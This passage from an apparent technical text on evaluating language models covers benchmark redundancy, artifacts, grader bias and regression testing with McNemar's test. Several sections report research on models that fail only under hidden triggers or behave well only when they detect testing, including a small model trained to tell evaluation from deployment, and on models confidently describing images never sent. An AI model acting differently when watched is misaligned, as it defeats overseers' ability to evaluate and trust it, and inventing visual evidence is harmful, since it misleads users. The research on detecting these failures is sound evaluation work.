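Developers also try to widen their coverage by running more benchmarks, and major releases now often come with 40 or more scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, though fewer than a quarter of the possible scores were available. Among models with scores on the same benchmarks, two numbers per model explained more than 90% of the variation in scores. The first number roughly measures general ability, and the second distinguishes strength in coding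 and long documents from strength in competition maths and web search.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method used a model's scores on five benchmarks to reproduce its other public scores, with a median error of 3.93 points. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because they chose the five benchmarks using the same data and counted those five scores as predictions with no error. In a stricter trial on 27 models, the method used only data from models released earlier, plus five scores for each new model, and the median error was 4.83 points.

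Forty good scores are therefore much weaker evidence than forty independent results would be, and a forty-first benchmark of a familiar kind may add very little. Benchmarks are still not interchangeable in a regression check, because a predicted score can miss a small drop. The length limit that Anthropic removed from Claude Code's instructions had lowered one evaluation by 3%, which is less than the typical error of these predictions. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also stress that running a benchmark can show where a model fails, even when its score was predictable.

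### Failures that need a trigger

So far this section has assumed that the tests are a random sample of real use, but most test sets are not. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models that fail only under some condition, the trigger, that is rare in testing and common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose test data contains little snow, sold to someone who drives in snow on nearly every trip. The Claude Code bug that appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour followed the same pattern, though the fault was in the software around the model.

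The result uses four symbols:

- ε (epsilon) is the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, or an upper limit on it.
- δ (delta) is the share of inputs in real use that contain the trigger, or a lower limit on it. It is larger than ε.
- L is the difference in average loss between inputs with the trigger and inputs without it. Loss measures how bad an output is, from 0 to 1.
- m is the number of tests.

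Two models might behave identically except when a trigger is present, in which case only the second misbehaves. If a random test contains the trigger with probability ε, all m tests miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ. When ε is 1 in 100,000 and m is 10,000, this is 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90. About 90% of the time, then, the developer cannot tell the two models apart from the test results and has to give the same estimate of risk for both.

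But their true risks differ by at least δL. Whatever estimate the developer gives, its errors for the two models must add up to at least that much, so the average error is at least half of it. Srivastava's proof uses a looser step and arrives at a quarter. For any way of estimating risk from the test results, the expected error on whichever of the two models it handles worse is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

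Suppose the trigger occurs in 10% of real conversations and always causes a failure that never happens otherwise, so δ = 0.1 and L = 1. The formula gives 0.1/4 × 0.90 ≈ 0.023, an error of at least 2.3 percentage points. A developer who wrongly applied the rule of three to 10,000 clean tests would put the failure rate below 0.03%, when the true rate would be 10%, or a million failures a day.

The developer would need about 300,000 tests of the same kind to have a 95% chance of encountering the trigger at least once, compared with 29 conversations picked at random from real use.

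Srivastava also considers testers who choose each input based on the earlier answers. The lower limit on their error is (εL/4)(1 − mε), which for the same figures is only about 2 in a million. This limit contains ε where the earlier one had δ because the proof places the trigger at random, which makes it as rare in use as in testing. The large errors return only if whoever controls the conditions of use holds a secret, like a cryptographic key, that produces the trigger and that the tester cannot work out. A saboteur might arrange this, but it is unlikely to result from an ordinary training mistake.

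### Equal scores, different models

Two models can also get the same score and then behave differently on inputs outside the test set. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made in training (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). On ordinary test photographs, the 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

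D'Amour and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. They call a training process underspecified when many different solutions do equally well on its data and its test, and chance determines which one it produces. They found similar variation among models that detect diabetic eye disease when the images came from a type of camera that was not in the training data. These models were small by today's standards, but the finding is still useful for regression checks because it shows that an unchanged score after retraining is weak evidence that behaviour outside the test has stayed the same.

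*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a more extreme version called normative indistinguishability. One model might follow its developer's rules everywhere, and another only in situations that resemble the test. If both would produce exactly the same test results, the developer cannot determine from those results which one it has. In Srivastava's setting, enough tests would eventually include the trigger, but here no test contains the situation in which the models differ.

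The theorem assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, that the model's behaviour can depend on cues that correlate with being tested, and that two possible models agree on everything the tester observes but differ elsewhere. Evaluation awareness would satisfy the second assumption, but so would an accidental dependence on the format of test questions. The conclusion follows almost immediately from the third assumption, so the theorem is only as relevant as that assumption is realistic. Santos-Grueiro says the theorem is not a universal impossibility result.

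A simulation shows how large the gap could be. Two software agents had to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always marked the safe bridge in the test layouts, but were present only half the time in "deployment". One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when guardrails were scarce. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting.

| Agent | Failures in testing | Failures in deployment |
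|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The agent that failed nearly half the time in deployment had done slightly better in testing. Testing it on a few layouts without guardrails would have revealed the problem, while a larger sample of the same layouts would not have.

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model was always correct when the instructions used the exact wording from training. When they were paraphrased, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time, and about two thirds of its answers contained neither label. Training can evidently produce this kind of split, but here varying the test's wording would have revealed that something was wrong.

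### How far the worst cases apply

These theorems limit what testing can guarantee, but they do not show how often real models fail in these ways. Srivastava constructed models to be as hard to test as possible, and says the bounds do not imply that typical trained models behave like them. Santos-Grueiro's lava agent took the shortcut because its rules required it to.

The regularity that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found suggests that real models usually don't behave arbitrarily on untested inputs, though a worst-case model could. A model that does well on five benchmarks generally does well on the others too, so test scores carry information about tasks outside the test. But the failures that Kim and colleagues measured were concentrated on a few inputs, as failures caused by a trigger would be. Neither study compared test inputs with real use, so neither shows how often a trigger is rare in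 one and common in the other. A developer can reasonably treat a good score as evidence about average performance on similar tasks, but as much weaker evidence that the model has no serious fault in an unusual situation.

### What sampling real conversations repairs

Picking tests at random from real traffic removes the gap between ε and δ, because a trigger that occurs in 10% of conversations will occur in about 10% of tests. It also makes the rule of three valid, provided the developer avoids near-duplicates, for example by taking only one conversation from each user. Rare failures are still hard to detect. A group of users that accounts for 1 in 10,000 conversations will contribute about one conversation to a sample of 10,000, but about 1,000 a day to a service that handles 10 million conversations a day.

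A sample also represents only the period it came from. Jones and colleagues observe that data from a beta test can make test queries more like real ones but cannot account for changes over time. A new version may itself change the mix of queries, since people who find it better at tax questions will probably ask it more of them. Jones and colleagues try to predict failures at a much larger scale than the test, but their forecasts also assume that the mix stays the same.

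Gaps in the sample can also distort estimates of risk. In Srivastava's analysis, a mismatch between the test distribution and real use causes an error in estimated risk of at most τL, where τ (tau) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any set of inputs. If privacy settings exclude 1% of conversations from the sample, there could be up to 100,000 failures a day among the excluded conversations, even if the other 99% had none.

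Finally, these calculations count only the failures that the grader detects. If the grader misses half of them at random, the bound after 10,000 clean tests doubles to 0.06%, or 6,000 failures a day. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, as when users give flattery a thumbs-up, even 10 million clean tests put no upper limit on how often that kind occurs.

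## Experiments that expose artifacts in test data

The rule of three treats every correct answer as a success. But a model can answer correctly by exploiting a dataset artifact, and asking more questions of the same kind will not reveal this. Researchers test for it by removing the information that a question should require, or by changing that information so that the right answer changes too. If a model still names the disease without the X-ray, it got the answer from something else. Because only that information differs between the two runs, the experiment can show what a score depends on.

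### Guessing from half a question

An influential early example comes from natural language inference. In this task a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). To build two large datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind.

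Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier scored 67.0% on SNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. It scored 53.9% and 52.3% on MultiNLI's two test sets, where the most common label scores about 35%.

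The crowd workers had left clues to the answers by working quickly. They often contradicted a premise by writing "nobody" or "no", or by saying that somebody was sleeping, which rules out most activities. They tended to write neutral hypotheses by adding a plausible detail, which made the sentence longer. Each item was still a valid question with a valid answer, and the artifact appeared only as a pattern across thousands of items, so a reviewer checking them one by one could easily have missed it.

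Models that read both sentences also did much better on items where the clues worked. The best of the three models scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. Some of that gap may be because the remaining items were harder for other reasons.

Test data can contain clues to the correct label that a particular model does not use. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested several models on MultiNLI hypotheses without their premises. One older model scored 45%, but BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet scored 35% to 36%, no better than always choosing the most common label. This is only weak evidence that these three models ignored clues in the hypotheses, because a model might do badly when the premise is missing and still rely on words like "no" when it has both sentences.

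In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) gave models both the premise and the hypothesis. They suspected that models assumed a premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples supported that rule and only 261 contradicted it. The rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but it wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" does too.

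Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 sentence pairs made from templates. For half of them, this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI but only 16%, 4% and 16% on the three groups of pairs that break the rules, where guessing would give 50%. Crowd workers got 77% of such pairs right, so the difficulty of the sentences does not fully explain BERT's low scores.

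When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 similar examples to the training data, BERT's score on HANS rose to 100%. When they repeated the training without some sentence types, BERT did well on several of the missing types but scored 0% on pairs such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" and "The tourists supported the authors", where the first sentence entails the second. The added data still contained many passive sentences with the opposite answer, and BERT had probably learned a new shortcut from them. A developer who trains a model on a diagnostic test can therefore get a perfect score without fully fixing the fault.

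### Medical questions without the images

More recent experiments remove images from tests of multimodal models, which take both pictures and text. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested models with and without the images on 743 multiple-choice questions from the NEJM benchmark and 1,141 from the JAMA benchmark, both named after medical journals. Each question pairs a short case description with one or more images, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. The researchers also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed require the images. Random guessing scores 20% on those questions.

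| Model | NEJM, with and without images | JAMA, with and without images | 175 items that need the image, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.89%, 67.56% | 86.59%, 82.91% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.95%, 65.01% | 84.84%, 74.93% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.89%, 67.03% | 84.75%, 82.65% | 61.7%, 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.91%, 66.49% | 80.46%, 78.44% | 58.9%, 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.90%, 37.28% | 69.94%, 68.89% | 46.3%, 3.4% |

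Without the images, GPT-5's score fell by less than four points on the JAMA items. It fell much further on the 175 items, but was still almost twice the score expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored far below chance on those 175 items because it often refused to answer. Refusing was arguably the right response, but it makes GPT-4o's large drop poor evidence that it uses images better than the other models do.

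Gu and colleagues also shuffled the answer options on the 175 items, which should not affect scores. Without images, GPT-5's score fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, a drop of ten questions, which is small enough that chance could explain much of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 lost similar amounts, and o4-mini's score did not change. With images, GPT-5 gained eight questions from the same shuffle. The result is consistent with models relying on the position of an answer, but it is the weakest evidence in the study.

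In a stronger test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image instead of removing it. For 40 NEJM items, they left the text unchanged but substituted a picture that made one of the wrong options correct. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, though the researchers note that the new pictures may have been harder to read. A model that ignored the picture and kept its old answer would have got almost every altered item wrong, so GPT-5 evidently used the picture on about half of them.

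### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro) on six benchmarks of general and medical image understanding. Without any images, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with them. On individual benchmarks, they kept between 60% and 99%.

These ratios are easy to misread because the scores include lucky guesses. On Gu and colleagues' 175 items, GPT-5 kept 37.7 / 66.3 ≈ 57% of its accuracy without images. Guessing would get 20% right, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to 17.7 / 46.3 ≈ 38%. The ratios in *Mirage* would also fall after this correction, especially on a yes-or-no benchmark, where guessing gets 50% right.

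Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, the model outscored all the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A model can therefore score highly on this benchmark without processing a single X-ray. The result does not show that the frontier models cheated or that the small model knows more radiology, because the small model was trained on questions from the same source, while the radiologists had to look at the X-rays.

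The models also rarely mentioned that an image was missing. When Asadi and colleagues asked 200 questions about pictures they had not attached, the models on average confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate and, in another case, counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Adding a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, 2026) reports rates of 57.3% to 75.0% among 14 models. According to Asadi and colleagues, models notice a missing image more often in ordinary chat products than through the API.

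Benchmarks differ greatly in how much they depend on their images. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered 46.1% of questions correctly without the image. But the accuracy gain from images ranged from 1.2 percentage points in one subject area to 77.3 in another. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) used yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer. LLaVA scored 94% with the image and 50% without it, because without it the model said "no" every time. A well-known test of whether ChatGPT could recognise prime numbers lacked this balance: it used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%.

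### An upload bug that a regression check would miss

The JAMA result suggests how an artifact could hide a serious fault from a regression check. Suppose a hospital software company uses GPT-5, runs the 1,141 JAMA items before each release, and flags any release whose accuracy falls by five points or more. A new release contains a bug that drops every uploaded image. Accuracy falls from 86.59% to 82.91%, a loss of 3.68 points, so the check does not flag the release and the company ships a product that cannot process images.

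The 13.33-point fall on the NEJM items would have set off the alarm. But if the company had mixed them with twice as many text-only questions, the overall score would have fallen by only 13.33 / 3 ≈ 4.4 points. Comparing individual answers would help somewhat, because a loss of 3.68 points on the JAMA items means that at least 42 answers changed from right to wrong. Engineers would still have to distinguish these negative flips from those that occur whenever they run a model twice. A more reliable check would use a few images that each show a different random number, because the model could not work out the number from the question.

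An artifact can also make an update look better than it is. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding with videos of rooms. They trained the model LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 questions made from the same templates but about other rooms. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1, which an ordinary regression check would record as a gain of 20.4 points. But the score also rose from 25.9 to 44.7 when the researchers withheld the videos. The model had evidently learned mostly how to answer the questions without watching.

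### Knowledge, memory and shortcuts

A high score without the image does not always indicate an artifact, because the text may contain enough information for an expert. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025) replaced the images in 60 Italian medical exam questions with blank placeholders. The accuracy of four models fell by 2.4 to 27.9 points. GPT-4o correctly diagnosed seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless skin growth, from a written description of a rough brown lesion with clear edges on a 73-year-old man, as a dermatologist might well have done. Felizzi and colleagues say they cannot distinguish such reasoning from memory of the exam.

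The JAMA scores may also have an innocent explanation. Clinicians who assessed the benchmarks for Gu and colleagues judged that most JAMA items were solvable from the text. If so, GPT-5's score of 82.91% without images largely measures medical knowledge, and it would be a mistake to report it as a measure of how well the model reads scans.

Brown and colleagues devised an experiment that separates a model's knowledge from patterns in the test. They divide a benchmark's questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has served as the test, so the model never trains on a question before answering it. If it does much better than it did before training, the questions must contain patterns that a model can learn.

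Training raised the text-only model's score from 24.7 to 42.7 on VSI-Bench and from 47.3 to 60.3 on CV-Bench, another test of vision. The patterns were simple. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions had the answer "2". In 60 of the 64 CV-Bench questions that asked whether books or another object was closer, the books were closer. Training made almost no difference to the text-only score on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions. Yet GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image, which suggests that it mostly used knowledge from its earlier training. A stronger model might still find patterns in MMMU that the text-only model missed.

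Knowledge is a less convincing explanation for the 175 NEJM items, whose text is often little more than "What is the diagnosis?". Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. This should make a question easier for someone who understands the case, and GPT-5's score with the images rose from 66.3% to 90.9%. Without the images, its score fell from 37.7% to exactly the 20% expected from guessing. The original wrong options had apparently given it clues or helped it recall questions it had seen in training.

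Asadi and colleagues found another sign of memorization. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark, although the name should not help a model answer questions about medicine or biology. The researchers do not claim that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

A high score keeps the upload bug from triggering the alarm, whether the model answers from sound medical knowledge or exploits a pattern. If the model describes an X-ray it never received, it also misleads the user about its evidence, even when the diagnosis is correct.

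### Graders with preferences of their own

Artifacts can also enter through the grader. When a second model compares two answers, it may favour one for its formatting, length or position. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five model graders pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased grader would call each pair a tie. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the formatted answer more often than the plain one, by a margin of 68 percentage points. The margin was 76 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 10 for GPT-4o.

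People seem to have a weaker preference for formatted answers. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the five graders chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but the difference is large enough to concern anyone who relies on a model grader. If an update only makes a chatbot use more bullet points, such a grader will probably score the new version higher. Training on that grader's scores would also reinforce the use of bullet points.

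Position bias varies widely between graders. For *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models. An unbiased grader that sees every pair in both orders should choose the first position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 came within half a percentage point of that, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away and Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away. Yet Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly consistent when it graded the same pairs again, so running a grader several times can make a biased result look reliable.

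Estimates of length bias depend on how it is measured. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict, while Soumik found that Llama 3.3 70B strongly favoured padded answers and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured concise ones. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), twelve graders chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and humans in 60.2%. Graders and humans did not really differ when the two answers were of similar length, but when one was at least twice as long, the graders chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than humans. The longer answers may also have differed in content. For graders that handle images, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length was a bigger problem than position.

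Newer models still have these problems. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of bias on graders including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. On average, the median 2026 grader changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would explain. The figure was 14.0 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7 for GPT-4o.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the grader each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. This can produce many ties, since the graders in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons. Soumik combined the swap with written criteria and step-by-step reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences was 11.5 points higher than with a plain prompt and no swap. But swapping the order cannot remove a preference for bullet points, because the formatted answer has them in either position. To detect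 that bias, a developer has to give the grader pairs that differ only in format, ideally with the same formatting differences as the old and new versions.

### Remedies and their limits

Developers can most easily detect artifacts in the questions by measuring an input-removed baseline, which is the model's score without the information it should need. This baseline requires a second run of the test but no new questions. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested models on 960 items with and without the image. They scored 57% to 94% with it and 49% to 60% without it. The paper then repeated its main analysis using only the items that each model had missed without the image.

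The wording of the prompt in that second run can affect the score. GPT-5.1 scored lower when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without comment. A baseline that uses such a prompt may therefore underestimate how well the model can score without the image. As Brown and colleagues point out, no baseline of this kind can detect an artifact in the image itself. For instance, a model might learn that X-rays with a certain hospital's label usually show serious disease. Removing the whole image would remove the label too, so the score would fall just as it would if the model had relied on signs of the disease.

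Counterfactual pairs can expose some of these cases. Each pair changes the detail that should decide the answer and keeps everything else the same, as in HANS and the swapped medical images. If two X-rays have the same label but only one shows a tumour, a model can't use the label to tell which one. Making good pairs takes expert work, and the altered version may be harder than the original. Developers may also train on a set of pairs once it is public, and a high score can then prove little, as with BERT's perfect score on HANS.

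Another approach is to delete the questions that models can answer without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three benchmarks, deleting every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions. On the full MMMU-Pro, one of the three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 76% to 68%, but on the remaining questions it trailed by 67.1% to 68.2%.

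This procedure also deletes good questions. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49% of the time, so about half the questions would be deleted even if every question needed its image. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, only 240 of 1,042 questions remained. The three models scored between 15.4% and 23.2% on them when given the images, which is close to the 20% expected from guessing, so these scores are weak evidence of which model sees better. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

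Deleting questions can also create new artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if researchers remove every contradiction containing the word "no", the word becomes a sign that the answer is not a contradiction. Brown and colleagues compared their cleaning of VSI-Bench with deleting the same number of questions at random. Cleaning widened the gap between the scores of a LLaVA-Video model they had trained with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points, while random deletion left the gap unchanged on average. But cleaning removed 54% of the questions, including 86% of one type and 2% of another, so the benchmark no longer tested the same mixture of skills.

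Asadi and colleagues also recommend private or regularly updated questions, because models eventually train on anything public. Keeping questions private prevents a model from memorising their answers, but the model can still learn patterns that they share with public questions. ReXVQA's test set was private, yet the text-only model still outscored the radiologists after being trained on the public questions. Outside researchers also can't run these experiments on a private test, so the developer has to look for the artifacts itself.

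## Checking a new version against the old one

A regression check gives both versions the same questions, so a lucky draw of easy questions helps both equally. This makes the check much more sensitive to differences between versions than comparing scores from two different tests. But its usefulness still depends on what the questions measure. For example, a model that keeps most of its score on X-ray questions when the images are removed can pass the check even if image upload is broken.

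### Broken answers behind a higher score

Suppose the old version gets 800 of 1,000 items right and the new one gets 810. The new version may have fixed 60 of the old one's errors and broken 50 of its right answers. It could also have broken none, or as many as 190 if it fixed all 200 errors. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version gets wrong, which is 50 / 800 = 6.25% in the first case.

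Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in real updates to publicly available models. The table gives some of their results.

| Update | Benchmark | Change in accuracy | Right answers that broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K (school maths) | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
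| Mistral 7B v0.2 to v0.3 | MATH (competition maths) | +1.8 points | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | HumanEval (programming) | +18.3 points | 17 of 67 (25.4%) |

These models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and are far weaker than today's leading ones, so the rates may not apply to those. Some of the broken answers were probably lucky guesses that the successor didn't repeat. Qwen2.5 got only about 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions right, and it had to choose among ten options without reasoning first.

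### Trying to predict which answers will break

Sheng and Lu tested whether any signal measurable when a model answers could warn that an update had broken that answer. One candidate was the new model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its own answer. Others compared the two versions, for example by how much the update had changed the probability of the same text. The researchers scored each signal by how often it ranked a random broken answer as riskier than a random answer that had stayed right, which a useless signal would do half the time.

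No signal was best for every task and every update. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence ranked the pair correctly 82% to 85% of the time. Comparisons between versions more often added useful information on programming and harder maths, where a model can write a fluent, confident answer that contains one fatal mistake. The old version's low confidence predicted which items would break fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but much less well on maths and code.

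The figure of 82% to 85% also depends on knowing which questions the old version got right, which a company serving live users does not know. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong.

Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the best of three trials, with Gemma on HumanEval, this corrected 5 of the 17 broken answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three problems. In the other two trials, a signal comparing the versions flagged 27% and 31% of the broken answers, but overall accuracy did not improve because the old version got other questions wrong. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so a real deployment would probably do worse. The signals also require access to the model's probabilities or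 internal activity, which many customers lack. For now, the reliable way to find broken answers is to run both versions and compare them.

### A test that uses only the disagreements

Once a developer has both sets of answers, they must decide whether a slightly lower score reflects a real loss or chance. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The researchers, who work at Amazon, designed their version for changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as quantization, which stores the model's numbers in fewer bits, but it works equally well for other updates.

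The first step is to sort the items into a two-by-two table. Here is an example with 10,000 items.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 4,470 | 530 (broken) |
| Old version wrong | 470 (repaired) | 4,530 |

Of 10,000 test items, both versions got the same 4,470 right and the same 4,530 wrong. The old version alone got 530 of the remaining items right, and the new version alone got the other 470. The old version therefore scores 4,470 + 530 = 5,000 and the new one 4,470 + 470 = 4,940, a loss of 0.6 percentage points. The whole difference comes from the 1,000 items on which the versions disagree, because the other items add the same amount to both scores.

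If the two versions were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a broken item or a repaired one, like the toss of a fair coin. In 1,000 tosses, the average number of heads is 500 and the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 15.8. The 530 broken items are 1.9 standard deviations above the average. The p-value, the chance of getting 530 or more, is about 0.03. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the developer would conclude that the new version is worse.

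This version of the test is one-sided because it checks only for a loss. A two-sided test, which checks for a change in either direction, would double the p-value to about 0.06.

An engineer who treated the two scores as independent would reach a different conclusion. With accuracy near 50%, each score has a standard error of 0.5 points, so their difference has a standard error of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 points. A loss of 0.6 points is then less than one standard error, and the p-value is about 0.2. This calculation is wrong because it allows for the chance that one version drew harder questions, when both versions answered the same questions.

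McNemar's test can detect a regression only when the new version breaks more items than it repairs. In the earlier example, with 50 broken items and 60 repaired, it gives no sign that the new version is worse. It gives little sign of improvement either, since chance alone would produce 60 or more repairs among 110 disagreements about 20% of the time. A developer who must not break certain answers has to check those answers individually, whatever the test result.

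### Small losses in real models

Kübler and colleagues ran variants of the model Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. The first two rows of the table list changes that should not affect the answers.

| Change | Broken | Repaired | Change in accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (second run) | 163 | 168 | +0.02 points | 0.63 |
| Different graphics processors | 327 | 363 | +0.14 points | 0.92 |
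| 8-bit weights and activations | 1,095 | 1,106 | +0.04 points | 0.60 |
| 8-bit attention and cache | 1,241 | 1,042 | −0.79 points | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 1,816 | 1,378 | −1.73 points | below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit variants changed almost the same number of answers, but only one made the model less accurate. A rule that rejected any version with more than 5% of its answers changed would have rejected both, while one that ignored accuracy losses below two points would have accepted them and the 4-bit variant.

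On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the change to 8-bit attention broke 453 of 20,282 answers and repaired 395, a net loss of 0.29 percentage points (p = 0.025). The paper's finding that the test can detect losses of 0.3% is based on this result. It is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because Kübler and colleagues tested more than a dozen variants and about one harmless change in 20 will produce a p-value below 0.05. But the same change clearly damaged the smaller model, which makes a real loss more likely here.

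Pooling the benchmarks can also hide a loss on only one of them. Another variant of the 8B model broke 577 answers and repaired 549 overall, an unremarkable difference, but on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it broke 17 and repaired 4. The worst of six results can look bad just by chance, so Kübler and colleagues simulated how bad it would look if chance were the only cause, and obtained a p-value of about 0.014. They recommend running this test alongside the pooled one.

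Items on which the two versions agree don't affect the result, so a developer can save money by leaving some of them out. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on MMLU-Pro, with some randomness, and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 questions whose answers 8-bit attention had changed. The shortened set would be poor at catching other kinds of fault, such as one that makes the model fail questions it had always got right.

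### Answers that change when nothing else does

When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command, 331 answers, or 1.3%, switched between right and wrong. When they changed only the software or hardware that ran the model, 2.4% to 2.8% of answers switched. They had set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always have picked its most probable next token. But computers round numbers as they calculate, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the order of the additions can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the server is processing together.

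*GYROval* (2026) describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same request 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. When the lab used software that removed the effect of processing requests together, all 1,000 responses were identical. Rounding matters most when the model is nearly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding significantly affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and had almost no effect on those near 0 or 1. A small difference also has more chances to matter in a long answer. In the second run by Kübler and colleagues, all but three of the 331 changed answers were on maths problems that require written working.

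A developer should compare the old version with itself before comparing it with the new one, because ordinary variation between runs can otherwise look like a regression. If both versions have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the old version will be right and the new one wrong (a negative flip) in a quarter of comparisons, even though the new version is no worse at that question.

Running each question several times makes it easier to tell which results have changed between versions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, borrowed a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's measurement error. Cacioli ran Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 ten times each on 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A comparison of single runs flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over the repeated runs. It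 also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed. A single run can easily miss a change because a model whose success rate on a question falls from 90% to 60% will still usually answer it correctly. Some of the mismatch may instead come from the temperature setting, which was zero for the single runs and 0.7 for the repeated ones.

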